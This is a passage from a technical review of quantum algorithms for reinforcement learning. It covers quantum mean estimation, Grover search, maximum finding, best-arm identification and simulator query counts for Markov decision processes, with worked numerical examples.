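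They describe the internal randomness by a variable ω that determines the reward rᵢ(ω) of every action. One call to the environment adds this reward to a bit c, where 1 + 1 counts as 0:

|i⟩|ω⟩|c⟩ → |i⟩|ω⟩|c + rᵢ(ω)⟩.

The learner can always put the actions i into superposition, but its control over ω varies:

- If it can also put ω into superposition, about √(Σ 1/Δᵢ²) calls are enough, and no algorithm can do better. The upper bound comes from earlier work, and Buchholz and colleagues extend the lower bound to this more general oracle.
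- If it can choose a value of ω and use it again, but cannot superpose different values, about √(Σ 1/Δᵢ⁴) calls are enough. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that this is optimal but have no proof.
- If every call uses a new, hidden ω, the learner needs about Σ 1/Δᵢ² calls, as many as a classical learner.

These rates leave out logarithmic factors, and the lower bounds assume that the reward probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. For 10,000 actions, where one is best and the others are each worse by ε = 0.01, the rates are as follows.

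| Control over ω | Calls | A = 10,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | √A/ε | 10⁴ |
| Choice and reuse | √A/ε² | 10⁶ |
| None | A/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Classical learner | A/ε² | 10⁸ |

Hidden randomness prevents faster averaging because a quantum estimate of an average needs a superposition over ω. The learner also loses the √A speedup from searching among the actions, even though it can still put them into superposition.

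The simplest example is a search in which only one action gives a reward and the oracle sometimes fails. With probability p, a call reverses the sign of that action's amplitude, and otherwise it does nothing. *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle* (2012) showed that this search takes on the order of A calls for any fixed failure rate. Buchholz and colleagues explain why with a new proof.

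With a reliable oracle, each call adds at most about wᵢ, the size of the amplitude on action i, to the distance between the learner's state if action i pays and its state if no action pays. The squares of the wᵢ sum to at most 1, so over all A actions the wᵢ sum to at most √A. After T calls, the distances for all the actions add up to at most about T√A. To find the paying action, whichever it is, the learner needs a total distance of order A, so T must be at least about √A. Quantum search reaches this limit.

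If the oracle can fail without notice, the learner's state becomes a random mixture of "the call worked" and "the call failed". Purity measures how mixed a state is: it equals 1 for a definite quantum state and is lower for a mixture. Buchholz and colleagues prove that the separation gained in one call is at most

2wᵢ · √(p/(1−p)) · √(purity lost in that call).

For each action, purity starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so its total loss over all calls is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total separation is at most 2√(p/(1−p)) · √(TA), instead of T√A. To reach a total of order A, the learner needs T of order A(1−p)/p. The separation grows only with √T, as in classical statistics, because the learner cannot undo a call whose outcome it does not know.

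The bound becomes weak when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 1/√A, or 1% for 10,000 actions, the bound is no higher than the usual limit of √A, so it does not rule out a speedup. Buchholz and colleagues also show that a search can be done with about √A/p calls if the oracle signals its failures.

Larger speedups can survive even unannounced failures. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (2024) shows how to turn any algorithm that makes q reliable queries into one that makes about q³ faulty ones, up to factors that depend on the output length and the logarithm of q. For search, this would raise the number of queries from √A to A^1.5, which eliminates the speedup, but an exponential advantage would remain exponential.

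The search speedup returns if the learner can choose ω and reuse it. Fixing ω fixes the reward of each action, so a second call adds the same bit again and erases the first result. The learner can therefore choose about 1/ε² values of ω, add up each action's rewards in superposition, mark the actions whose average exceeds a threshold, and repeat the calls to erase the sums. This keeps the state pure, so about √A rounds are enough, but each round still needs about 1/ε² calls for ordinary averaging.

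A simulator that lets its user set the random seed offers at least this level of control, and a program on the learner's own quantum computer also allows superposition. But such control makes the usual definition of regret meaningless. Buchholz and colleagues note that a learner with access to ω could repeat a lucky value and incur no regret. The source-code argument can therefore justify counting samples, but not measuring regret in the usual way.

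### Building access to physical environments

In *Framework for learning agents in quantum environments* (2015), Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel examine how a learner might gain coherent access to an environment that is not a program. The main obstacle is that an environment normally does not return the learner's actions. If there are three actions but only two replies, at least two actions lead to the same reply, so a record of which one the learner chose has to remain in the environment. This record prevents interference, as the leftover random bits of a program do.

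The MDP alone does not determine whether the obstacle exists. *Exponential improvements for quantum-accessible reinforcement learning* (Dunjko, Liu and colleagues, 2017) explains that many quantum systems can behave identically for ordinary actions and differently for superpositions of them. Every environment with fixed-length episodes has a suitable quantum version, but a given physical environment may not be that version.

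The 2015 proposal also lets the learner collect the parts of the environment's memory that the environment no longer uses (register scavenging) and change parts still in use (register hijacking). Neither power changes the rules that determine the environment's replies and rewards.

Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel (2018), in *Advances in Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure for a deterministic environment with episodes of M steps and a single reward:

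1. The learner sets the environment's reward bit to √½|0⟩ − √½|1⟩. Flipping this bit only multiplies its state by −1.
2. It plays an episode with a superposition of action sequences. Sequences that earn the reward acquire a minus sign. The environment now holds the actions, and the learner holds the replies.
3. The learner puts the replies back into the environment's memory and sets the reward bit to √½|0⟩ + √½|1⟩, which a flip does not change.
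4. It runs a second episode with the same actions. The operations that wrote the replies are their own inverses, so they now erase them.

The result is the original superposition of action sequences with a minus sign on each rewarded one, so the procedure acts as the kind of oracle that quantum search requires. The two episodes take 2M steps. The count in the 2017 paper is about 5M because it also includes the steps used to collect and replace registers.

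For the 30-step combination lock with two actions, quantum search needs about √(2³⁰), or 33,000, uses of this oracle. Each use takes 60 steps, so the search takes about two million steps, compared with some 32 billion for random play. But the systematic classical learner described earlier needs at most 62 episodes, or 1,860 steps. The quadratic speedup applies to searching through whole action sequences, which is a poor method for this lock.

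If the environment is random, the learner also needs access to the register that holds the environment's random choices, just as it needs access to the leftover register of the transition oracle. In the 2015 paper, Dunjko and colleagues explicitly assume that such a register exists. If some physical processes are random without leaving any such record, there is no register for the learner to access.

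They also prove that a quantum learner cannot reduce the number of interactions if a device records every action and reply, because the record acts like a measurement. Clinical trials, for example, keep such records. Their quantum learners therefore need periods of unrecorded interaction, and anyone checking the learners' performance has to do so before or after those periods.

Dunjko and colleagues name future quantum networks, nano-scale robots inside quantum experiments, and a learner's internal model as possible applications, but they do not claim that the procedure would work for real macroscopic environments. Even in physics experiments, applying the inverse may be impossible. Tang and Wright give the example of gravitational waves from two merging black holes, where applying the inverse would mean running the merger backwards.

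Researchers can run small experiments when they build the environment themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (Bukov and Marquardt, 2026) cites 2021 work by Saggio and colleagues that used photonic circuits to obtain a quantum speedup in reinforcement learning.

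## Quantum mean estimation and maximum finding

Value iteration repeatedly averages values over next states and picks the best of several actions. A quantum learner can estimate an average to within ε using about 1/ε queries instead of 1/ε², and can find the largest of N values using about √N queries instead of N. Both reductions come from the same rotation of a quantum state.

### A rotation by a fixed angle

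The two coins from the classical lower bound come up "stay" with probabilities 0.990 and 0.991, and "fall" otherwise. A classical learner needs at least 26,000 flips to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

We write f for the probability of a fall. The operation U prepares the coin state √(1−f)|stay⟩ + √f|fall⟩. We can draw this state as an arrow of length 1, with "stay" on the horizontal axis and "fall" on the vertical. The arrow's angle θ to the horizontal satisfies sin θ = √f, so it is 5.74° for f = 0.010 and 5.44° for f = 0.009. A measurement gives "fall" with probability sin²θ.

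Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000), in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, turn this arrow in rounds. Each round consists of two reflections:

1. The learner flips the sign of the "fall" part, which moves the arrow from θ to −θ.
2. It reflects the arrow in the line of the original coin state, which moves it from −θ to 3θ. To do this, it applies U†, flips the sign of everything except the starting state |0⟩, and applies U again.

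The learner can perform the second step without knowing the original coin state, because U† returns that state to |0⟩ whatever f is. The method therefore needs the inverse of U.

Every further round adds another 2θ. After m rounds the arrow is at (2m+1)θ, and the learner has used U or U† 2m+1 times. The small difference between the two coins grows in proportion:

| Uses of U and U† | Angle between the two arrows | "Fall" if the coin is 0.990 | "Fall" if the coin is 0.991 |
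|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3° | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 105 | 31° | 79% | 27% |
| 297 | 88° | 99.1% | 0.3% |

One measurement after about 100 uses identifies the coin correctly roughly three times out of four, and about 300 uses make the answer almost certain. The exact number of uses matters because the arrows have to stop where their chances of giving "fall" differ most. After 101 uses, the chances are 41% and 3%.

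### Why the error falls as 1/n

Over n classical flips, the expected difference between the two coins' counts grows like n and the random variation in each count grows like √n, so the ratio of the difference to the variation grows only like √n. In the quantum procedure, the angle between the arrows also grows like n, but the only randomness comes from the final measurement, which is no noisier after 300 uses than after one. The error in θ therefore falls as 1/n.

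A learner that does not already know the two candidate values cannot determine θ from the arrow's final position alone, because after 105 uses the arrow has passed a full turn and many values of θ lead to the same position. Brassard and colleagues solve this by putting the number of rounds into superposition. A counter register holds every number j from 0 to M−1, and the branch with counter j runs j rounds. The amplitudes repeat as j increases, with a period that depends on θ. A quantum Fourier transform, which extracts the frequency of a repeating pattern, then reveals θ.

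This is amplitude estimation. With probability at least 81%, the error in f is at most

2π√(f(1−f))/M + π²/M².

The factor √(f(1−f)) is the standard deviation of a single flip. By this formula, estimating f = 0.010 to within 0.0005, half the difference between the coins, takes about 1,270 rounds, or about 2,500 uses of U and U†. A classical learner needs about 68,000 flips for the same accuracy and confidence. Ten times the accuracy takes 25,000 uses in the quantum case and 6.8 million flips in the classical one.

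The uses have to follow one another on a single state. If the learner measures after every use, it gets only ordinary coin flips, and 105 of them contain about one fall for either coin. Splitting the work among several machines also loses part of the gain. Suppose the learner divides n uses into k separate chains and averages the results. Each chain has an error of about k/n, and averaging reduces this to (√k)/n. With 10,000 uses, 100 chains of 100 give an error ten times as large as one long chain. *Quantum Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimator* (Hamoudi, 2021) proves that a learner with only stored copies of the coin state gains no speedup in estimating an average.

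### From coins to averages

To estimate the average of something other than a coin flip, the learner can turn its values into probabilities. For the machine that always runs hard, with γ = p = ½, the next state is worth 1.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. Dividing by the largest possible value, 2, gives 0.8 and 0.4. The learner attaches an extra qubit that would give 1 with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The overall probability of a 1 is 0.6, which amplitude estimation can estimate. Doubling that estimate gives the average value, 1.2.

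However, the extra qubit adds its own randomness. Its outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, or 0.98 on the original scale, while the value of the next state has a standard deviation of only 0.4. If both next states had value 1.2, the true standard deviation would be zero, but the error formula would still contain 0.98. The total-variance argument, which removed the last surplus factor of Γ from the classical count, works only if the error scales with the true standard deviation σ.

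Montanaro (2015), in *Quantum speedup of Monte Carlo methods*, gives a routine that achieves this when the learner knows an upper bound on σ. It runs the program once, subtracts the result from all later values to centre them roughly on zero, and divides by the bound. It then sorts the values into ranges of increasing size and estimates each range's contribution separately, ignoring very large values because they are so rare. It uses the program about σ/ε times, up to logarithmic factors, with the bound in place of σ. For σ = 1 and four correct decimal places, Montanaro puts the classical requirement at over 100 million runs, whereas σ/ε is 10,000.

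A learner with a loose bound on σ makes more queries than necessary, about 100 times as many if it assumes σ ≤ 10 when σ is actually 0.1. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in their 2021 algorithm for MDPs, because the spread of the next state's value differs between state-action pairs and the learner does not know it. They first estimated each spread with the simpler routine and added a safety margin.

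Hamoudi's routine doesn't require a bound. It discards all values above a cutoff b, chosen so that a value reaches b with probability 1/n². For non-negative values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the discarded part of the average to √(E[X²])/n, where E[X²] is the average squared value, so the error from the cutoff stays within the method's tolerance. Finding b takes about n quantum queries, whereas classical sampling would need about n² draws to see such rare values.

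Kothari and O'Donnell (2022), in *Mean estimation when you have the source code*, also removed the logarithmic factors, which come to about 60 for n = 10,000 if the logarithms are natural. Their method multiplies each value y's part of the superposition by a complex number of magnitude 1 and angle −2 arctan y, which is close to −2y for small y, rather than converting values into an extra qubit's probabilities. The learner alternates this step with a reflection in the original state, as in amplitude estimation. If the average of y² is at most 1, each round turns the state by an angle close to twice the average of y, and about 1/ε rounds are enough to measure that angle.

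| Routine | What the learner must know beforehand | Error after about n uses |
|---|---|---|
| Brassard and colleagues | Values lie between 0 and 1 | √(μ(1−μ))/n, where μ is the average |
| Montanaro | An upper bound on σ | (bound on σ)/n, up to logarithms |
| Hamoudi | Nothing about σ | σ/n, up to logarithms |
| Kothari and O'Donnell | Nothing about σ | σ/n |

All four need the inverse, and repeating any of them about log(1/δ) times and taking the median reduces the chance of failure to δ.

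No routine can improve on an error of σ/n by more than a constant factor. Hamoudi's proof compares two random variables that are almost always 0. With probability 1/n², the first equals about nσ and the second about −nσ. Their averages differ by about 2σ/n, so an estimator with error below σ/n would distinguish them. The rare outcome has an amplitude of only 1/n, so each query can shift the learner's state by only about that much, and telling the two variables apart takes on the order of n queries.

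Kothari and O'Donnell also use their routine to recover a result by Belovs on telling any two known distributions apart. If H is the Hellinger distance between them, classical learners need about 1/H² samples and quantum learners about 1/H queries. For the two coins, H is 0.00516, which gives roughly 38,000 samples and 190 queries.

### Several averages at once

If each classical sample contains d numbers, the learner can estimate all d means from the same samples. Amplitude estimation encodes one mean in one angle, so the simplest quantum approach divides the queries among the d means.

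Cornelissen, Hamoudi and Jerbi (2021), in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Multivariate Mean Estimation*, found a better method and proved how far it can go. Let V be the sum of the d variances, and measure the error as the straight-line distance between the estimated and true vectors of averages. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible error after n queries is

- √(V/n) if n ≤ d, the same as for a classical learner;
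- √(dV)/n if n > d, which is smaller than the classical error by a factor of √(n/d).

For 100 averages with variance 1 each, 100 queries give no quantum advantage. With 10,000 queries, the quantum error is 0.01 instead of the classical 0.1, and with a million it is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The quantum method encodes weighted sums of the averages in angles, for many choices of weights in superposition, and then recovers all the averages with a Fourier transform.

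The dependence on d matters when a learner estimates all the transition probabilities of a state-action pair. These are the means of S variables, each equal to 1 when a particular next state occurs and 0 otherwise. Their variances sum to less than 1, so the Euclidean error after n queries is about √S/n, and the sum of the absolute errors is at most √S times that, or about S/n. Keeping this sum below ε therefore takes about S/ε queries, compared with S/ε² samples classically, which improves the dependence on ε but not on S.

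### Grover's search

In estimation, the arrow's final position reveals an unknown angle. In search, the learner uses the same rotation to bring the arrow upright, so that the measurement almost always gives the desired outcome.

Suppose one of N items is marked, and the learner can check any item, or a superposition of items, for the mark. The learner starts with an equal superposition of all N items. The marked item has probability 1/N, so the angle θ between the starting state and the unmarked part of that state is about 1/√N radians. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and reflects the result about the starting state, which rotates the state by 2θ towards the marked item. Reaching the marked item takes about a quarter turn, or (π/4)√N rounds.

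For N = 10,000, the angle starts at 0.57°, and 78 rounds bring it to almost exactly 90°. The measurement then gives the marked item with a probability above 99.99%. Another 78 rounds would turn the arrow past the vertical and reduce that probability to about 0.01%. A classical search for the marked item checks about 5,000 items on average.

Brassard and colleagues describe Grover's search as a special case of amplitude amplification. If a quantum procedure succeeds with probability f, amplitude amplification finds a success after about 1/√f uses of the procedure and its inverse, while simple repetition takes about 1/f attempts. When f is unknown, the learner does not know how many rounds to run, so it picks a random number below a limit, checks the result, and raises the limit by a constant factor after each failure. This increases the expected number of uses by a constant factor. Grover's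 search takes about √(N/t) rounds to find one of t marked items among N.

### The largest of N values

Dürr and Høyer (1996), in *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum*, turned search into a way of finding the smallest entry in a list. With the order reversed, it finds the largest:

1. The learner picks an item at random as the threshold.
2. It marks every item with a larger value and searches for a marked one.
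3. If the search finds a larger item, that item becomes the new threshold.
4. The learner repeats steps 2 and 3 until a fixed time limit and returns the last threshold.

The early searches are cheap because many items beat the threshold, and most ranks never become the threshold at all. Dürr and Høyer prove that the r-th best item does so with probability 1/r. For 10,000 items, the threshold changes only about nine times on average. When it is the r-th best item, r−1 items are better, and the search takes at most 4.5√(N/(r−1)) rounds on average. The expected total is thus at most

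4.5√N · Σ 1/(r√(r−1)), summed over r from 2 to N.

The terms fall like r^(−1.5), so their sum is bounded for any list length, and the total is at most 11.25√N. Setting up the searches adds 0.7(log₂N)² steps. Given twice the expected time, the learner finds the best item with probability at least ½, and c repetitions raise this bound to 1 − 2^(−c).

The constants matter for short lists. For 10,000 items, one run may take up to about 2,500 steps. The seven runs needed to guarantee a 99% chance of success may take 17,500, while a classical learner can read all 10,000 entries. For 100 million items, seven runs take at most 1.6 million steps.

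### When the values are only estimates

In reinforcement learning, the list would contain the values of the A actions in a state, but the learner has to estimate these values. To combine mean estimation and maximum finding, the learner runs mean estimation on a superposition of actions and leaves out the final measurement, so each action is paired with a superposition of possible estimates.

Dürr and Høyer's method assumes that each item has one fixed value. Suppose an action's estimate is 1.79 or 1.81 with equal probability and the threshold is 1.80. The action is then half marked and half unmarked. It also has no fixed rank, so the 1/r rule no longer applies. Doriguello points out that this can make the method fail, and that some earlier papers, including the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, overlooked the problem.

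Doriguello instead uses a more general routine by van Apeldoorn and others, which takes a threshold m and any operation that prepares a superposition of numbers. If measuring the superposition would give a number of at least m with probability P, the routine finds such a number with about 1/√P uses of the operation and its inverse. The same action may appear in the superposition with several different numbers. When all A actions have equal weight, good estimates of the best action have a total probability of about 1/A, so the routine can find one with about √A uses.

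Very wrong estimates are a separate problem. Suppose there are A = 10,000 actions, and each estimate has a 1% chance of being far too high. These errors have a total probability of about 0.01, a hundred times the best action's share of 0.0001. A search for high values would then return an overestimated action about 99% of the time. The chance of a bad estimate must therefore be much smaller than 1/A. Repeating an estimate and taking the median makes failure exponentially less likely, so only a logarithmic number of repetitions is needed.

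### Finding the best arm

The simplest problem that needs both routines is identifying the best action, or arm, of a multi-armed bandit. One example is choosing a move in a board game by playing random games from the position after each move, using a program to decide who won, and counting the wins.

Directly combining quantum mean estimation with maximum finding means estimating every arm accurately enough to tell the best from the second best. If the means of those two arms differ by Δ, this takes about √A/Δ queries for A arms, the square root of the A/Δ² samples that a similar classical method uses. But it puts as much effort into an arm with a much lower mean as into the second best.

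*Quantum Exploration Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that varies the amount of work it does for each arm. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs √(Σ 1/Δᵢ²) queries, the square root of the classical count, where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm and arm i.

The algorithm applies amplitude estimation to a superposition of arms, with an error of ½, then ¼, and so on. The computation stops in arm i's branch once that arm is clearly below a threshold near the top, which takes about 1/Δᵢ queries. Ordinary amplitude amplification would run every branch for the longest running time. Ambainis's refinement replaces that time with the root mean square of the running times, about √((Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²)/A). The best arm has probability 1/A in the superposition, so amplifying it multiplies the number of queries by √A, for a total of about √(Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²).

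The threshold has to lie between the probabilities of the best and second-best arms, which the learner does not know. A second routine uses the same stopping procedure to estimate how many arms have probabilities above a given level. The learner can locate both probabilities by repeatedly narrowing the range for each to three fifths of its width. For a gap of 0.01, this takes at most 13 repetitions.

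Suppose there are 10,000 arms. The best gives a reward with probability 0.60, the second-best with probability 0.59, and the other 9,998 with probability 0.40. The second-best arm contributes 1/0.01² = 10,000 to the sum of inverse squared gaps, and the others contribute 1/0.20² = 25 each, or about 250,000 in total.

| | Equal effort for every arm | Effort adapted to the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classical samples | 100,000,000 | 260,000 |
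| Quantum queries | 10,000 | 510 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are large for the adaptive quantum algorithm. Wang, You and colleagues put the logarithmic factor at about the sixth power of log(A/(δΔ)), where Δ is the smallest gap. With δ = 0.01, this factor is roughly 350 million in this example, so the proven bound is far above the classical figure of 260,000. They list reducing this power as an open problem. The figures also exclude rewards lost during the search, which *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Stochastic Linear Bandits Enjoy Logarithmic Regrets* (2022) addresses.

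If any arm within ε of the best is good enough, the number of queries needed falls to the smaller of √A/ε and √(Σ 1/Δᵢ²), again up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.5 in the example, about 200 queries would be enough.

Wang, You and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for reward probabilities that stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Their proof compares the original bandit with versions in which one of the weaker arms has been made slightly better than the original best arm, and bounds how much a single query can help distinguish them. The condition is needed because small differences between probabilities are easier to detect near 0 and 1. The error of amplitude estimation contains the factor √(f(1−f)), where f is the probability being estimated. This factor is 0.5 for a fair coin but only about 0.1 for a coin that lands heads once in a hundred flips.

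## Quantum algorithms for learning from a simulator

With a simulator, a classical learner needs about SAΓ³/ε² samples to find an ε-optimal policy. For a quantum learner that can query the transition oracle, the best known query counts grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and some grow like √A instead of A, but all are proportional to S.

Most of the exponents follow from which factors the two quantum subroutines reduce. Mean estimation reduces the number of samples needed for one average to its square root, and maximum finding does the same to the factor for the number of actions. Neither reduces the number of rounds of value iteration or the factor for the number of states. In plain value iteration, for example, each average takes Γ⁴/ε² classical draws or Γ²/ε quantum queries. Both learners need about Γ rounds, so the totals per state-action pair are Γ⁵/ε² draws and Γ³/ε queries. The square root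 of the classical total would be Γ^2.5/ε.

### Estimating every action

Wang and colleagues built two quantum algorithms on the classical method of Sidford and colleagues. The first keeps all three classical techniques (monotonicity, variance reduction and the total-variance argument) and replaces the sampling with quantum mean estimation. It runs in log₂(Γ/ε) epochs of about Γ · ln(4Γ/ε) rounds each, and every epoch halves the error. For Γ = 100 and ε = 0.1, that means 10 epochs of 901 rounds.

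Let v₀ be the stored values at the start of an epoch and u the error the epoch has to reach. The learner then does the following:

1. For every state-action pair, it estimates the variance of v₀ at the next state, using separate estimates of the averages of v₀² and v₀. Call the result y.
2. For every pair, it estimates the average of v₀ to within 0.01 · ε√(y+1)/Γ^1.5 and subtracts this margin from the estimate.
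3. Now the rounds begin. In every state, the learner picks the action with the highest current q. If this q is at least as high as the stored value, it replaces the stored value and action.
4. For every pair, it estimates the average of v − v₀, the change since the epoch began, to within 0.01 · u/Γ and again subtracts the margin.
5. It sets q(s, a) to r(s, a) plus γ times the sum of the results from steps 2 and 4, or to zero if that is negative. Then it returns to step 3.

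The subtractions and the replacement rule provide monotonicity, so the stored values never exceed what the stored policy really earns.

The main saving comes from step 2. The number of queries the mean estimation routine needs is about the bound on the standard deviation divided by the permitted error. Both contain the factor √(y+1), which cancels, so every pair needs about Γ^1.5/ε queries whatever its variance. Pairs with widely scattered next-state values get a larger margin, but by the total-variance argument, the margins along a trajectory still add up to only a small fraction of ε.

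The 1 in √(y+1) is there because the learner knows the variance only approximately. Wang and colleagues use the high end of the estimated range both as the standard deviation that the routine assumes and to set the permitted error. Making the permitted error proportional to the low end would be more cautious but would take more queries. If the estimated standard deviation is 1.1 and may be wrong by 1, the routine has to assume 2.1 while the permitted error is proportional to 0.1, so the learner makes 21 times as many queries as it would if the two matched. This factor grows without limit as the estimate approaches 1. Using the high end makes the permitted error too large for pairs with little variance, but their proof shows that the excess adds only a few per cent of ε.

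The other steps also use queries. In step 1, v₀² ranges up to Γ² and the learner needs its average to within 1, which takes Γ² queries. In step 4, v − v₀ is at most 2u and the permitted error is proportional to u/Γ, so each round takes about Γ queries per pair and the whole epoch about Γ². The total is

SA · (Γ^1.5/ε + Γ²),

up to logarithmic factors. In Γ and ε, the first term is the square root of the classical count. It dominates only when ε is below 1/√Γ, whereas the classical algorithm reaches its best rate for any ε below 1. The range shrinks because the estimates in step 4 become cheaper but the number of rounds stays the same. Their classical cost of Γ³ falls only to Γ², while the main term falls all the way from Γ³/ε² to Γ^1.5/ε.

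For S = A = 100, Γ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal. Each is 10⁴ queries per state-action pair, or about 10⁸ queries over all pairs. The classical count is 10¹².

### Searching among the actions

The first algorithm measures an estimate for every state-action pair, so its count is proportional to A. The second algorithm of Wang and colleagues measures only the winning action in each state. It has no epochs, and in every round it does the following for each state s:

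1. It sets up an operation that takes an action a and computes an estimate of the next state's average value to within ε/(4Γ), minus this margin. The learner does not measure the result.
2. It extends the operation so that it multiplies the estimate by γ and adds the reward r(s, a).
3. It runs quantum maximum finding over a superposition of all actions and measures the best action and its value.
4. It replaces the stored value and action if the new value is at least as high.

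Because the values range up to Γ, one estimate takes about Γ²/ε queries. Maximum finding runs this estimation about √A times in each of the S states, and repeats this for about Γ rounds, for a total of about S√AΓ³/ε queries. This bound holds for every ε up to Γ. The learner obtains a near-optimal policy and its values but not q∗, because it never records the values of the actions it rejects.

In the example, the second algorithm's query count is 10¹⁰, a hundred times that of the first. Searching divides the count by √A = 10, but giving up variance reduction and the total-variance argument multiplies it by Γ^1.5 = 1,000. The second algorithm needs fewer queries than the first only when A exceeds Γ³, which is a million actions here.

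### Why variance reduction blocks maximum finding

Variance reduction saves queries because the learner estimates the average of v₀ once and looks it up in every later round. This requires a table with an estimate for every state-action pair. The learner has to measure SA estimates to fill the table, so it has already made a number of queries proportional to A before it compares any actions. Searching the finished table faster would not reduce the number of queries to the simulator.

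The learner could instead leave the estimates of v₀ unmeasured and search over them in superposition. But maximum finding repeatedly prepares and erases these estimates, and its final measurement gives only the maximizing action, so no estimates are stored for the next round. The learner then has to repeat the main estimate in every round, which variance reduction was meant to avoid.

### Tasks that end after H steps

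Two papers from 2025 extend both algorithms to tasks with a fixed horizon. *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* allows transition probabilities to change from step to step. Ambainis and colleagues assume they stay the same, but note that extending their result to changing probabilities is straightforward. The two papers independently reach the same query count, the smaller of SAH^2.5/ε and S√AH³/ε.

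The second expression is the discounted count with H in place of Γ, but the first has an extra factor of H. With fixed transitions, a classical learner can use the same list of draws to average the value function at each of the H steps.

A quantum estimate made for one value function cannot be reused for another, because the function enters the calculation before the measurement and the measured angle depends on it. Suppose there are three possible next states with values 0, 1 and 2, and the estimated average is 1. The process might always reach the middle state, or it might reach each of the outer states half the time. If the values at another step are 0, 1 and 4, the average is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the learner cannot tell from the earlier estimate which is right. Ambainis and colleagues therefore start a new estimate for each of the H steps, and each estimate takes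 H^1.5/ε calls to the simulator.

If the transitions change from step to step, the classical learner cannot reuse its list either, and its count rises from SAH³/ε² to SAH⁴/ε². The quantum count stays the same because the quantum learner already makes a separate estimate for each step.

The two papers differ in the range of ε for which the good rate holds. *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* estimates every variance to within a constant, as Wang and colleagues do, which adds a term of SAH³ and restricts the good rate to ε below about 1/√H. Ambainis and colleagues use the mean estimation routine of Kothari and O'Donnell and choose the accuracy of the variance estimates based on ε. The term for estimating the variances then never exceeds the main term, so the rate holds for ε up to 1.

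### Average reward

Ambainis and colleagues also give a quantum algorithm for tasks that run forever without a discount. It finds a policy within ε of the best average reward per step using about SB√A/ε queries, where B is a known upper bound on the bias span. The classical count is SAB/ε², so the quantum algorithm improves the dependence on A and ε but not on B.

The theorem needs a condition that the classical result does not. Each round of value iteration with a discount shrinks the difference between two guesses by a factor of γ, but without a discount the difference might never shrink. Ambainis and colleagues therefore assume that the Bellman update is a span contraction. This means that, for some fixed J and ν < 1, the span of the difference (its largest entry minus its smallest) after J updates is at most ν times what it was before.

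The machine that breaks with probability ½ when run hard meets this condition with J = 1 and ν = ½. Let d be the value of the working state minus the value of the broken one. One update replaces d with the larger of 0.9 and 1 − d/2, which shrinks the difference between any two guesses for d by at least half. For example, guesses of 0 and −2 become 1 and 2, so their difference falls from 2 to 1.

An environment with two states that always lead to each other violates the condition. Each update swaps the two values and adds the rewards, so the difference between two guesses changes sign without shrinking. Zurek and Chen's classical guarantee covers this environment.

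When the condition holds, about log(1/ε) rounds are enough. The values span at most 2B throughout, so each estimate takes about B/ε queries, and maximum finding contributes a factor of √A. The expression S√AB/ε treats J and ν as constants, so it omits the additional rounds needed when J is large. For example, J would be about a thousand in an environment where differences take a thousand steps to fade. Ambainis and colleagues leave weakening the assumption to future work.

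### Keeping the total-variance argument inside the search

The second algorithm of Wang and colleagues omits two classical techniques, variance reduction and the total-variance argument. Only variance reduction conflicts with quantum maximum finding, so Doriguello leaves it out and restores the total-variance argument.

This is possible because the routine of Kothari and O'Donnell estimates an average to within θσ using about 1/θ queries, without knowing the standard deviation σ in advance. The learner can run it on a superposition of actions with the same θ, and each action automatically gets an error in proportion to its own σ. For the discounted problem, Doriguello sets θ = ε/(5Γ^1.5). In each state and round, the algorithm works as follows:

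1. In superposition over the actions, the learner estimates the average value of the next state to within θσ.
2. It also estimates the variance σ² to within θΓ². It needs this to know how much to subtract in the next step.
3. It subtracts θ times the estimated standard deviation, plus a small allowance of θ^1.5Γ for the error in the variance. It then multiplies by γ and adds the reward.
4. It searches for the action with the highest result and measures that action and its value.

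The standard deviations along a trajectory add up to at most about Γ^1.5, so the errors from steps 1 and 3 add up to at most 2θΓ^1.5 = 0.4ε. With the remaining terms included, the total error stays below ε for every ε up to √Γ.

Each estimate takes about Γ^1.5/ε queries. The search over actions multiplies this by √A, repeating it for every state multiplies it by S, and the rounds multiply it by Γ, for a total of S√AΓ^2.5/ε. This is lower than the older search-based algorithm's total by a factor of √Γ. A classical learner using the same techniques would need Γ³/ε² draws per state-action pair in each of Γ rounds, or SAΓ⁴/ε² in total.

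Doriguello treats the discounted problem as a task that ends after Γ · ln(Γ/ε) steps, because the rewards beyond that point are worth at most ε. For Γ = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 691 steps. The algorithm therefore also works when rewards and transition probabilities change over time. Doriguello knows of no earlier simulator result, classical or quantum, for this version of the discounted problem. If the environment is fixed, an added monotonicity rule produces a single policy that the learner can use at every step, and the guarantee then covers ε up to 1.

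For tasks with H steps, the count is S√AH^2.5/ε, which never exceeds either of the two counts from 2025. Dropping variance reduction does not raise the count here, because the quantum learner already had to repeat its main estimate at every step. With S = A = H = 100 and ε = 0.1, both older counts are 10¹⁰ and the new one is 10⁹.

In the discounted problem, the query count of Doriguello's algorithm grows faster with Γ than that of the first algorithm of Wang and colleagues, because the first algorithm makes its main estimate only once per epoch. The counts are S√AΓ^2.5/ε for Doriguello's algorithm and SAΓ^1.5/ε for the first, so Doriguello's is lower only if A exceeds Γ². This takes more than 100 actions for Γ = 10 and more than 10,000 for Γ = 100. In the example with 100 actions, Doriguello's algorithm needs 10⁹ queries, ten times as many as the first algorithm.

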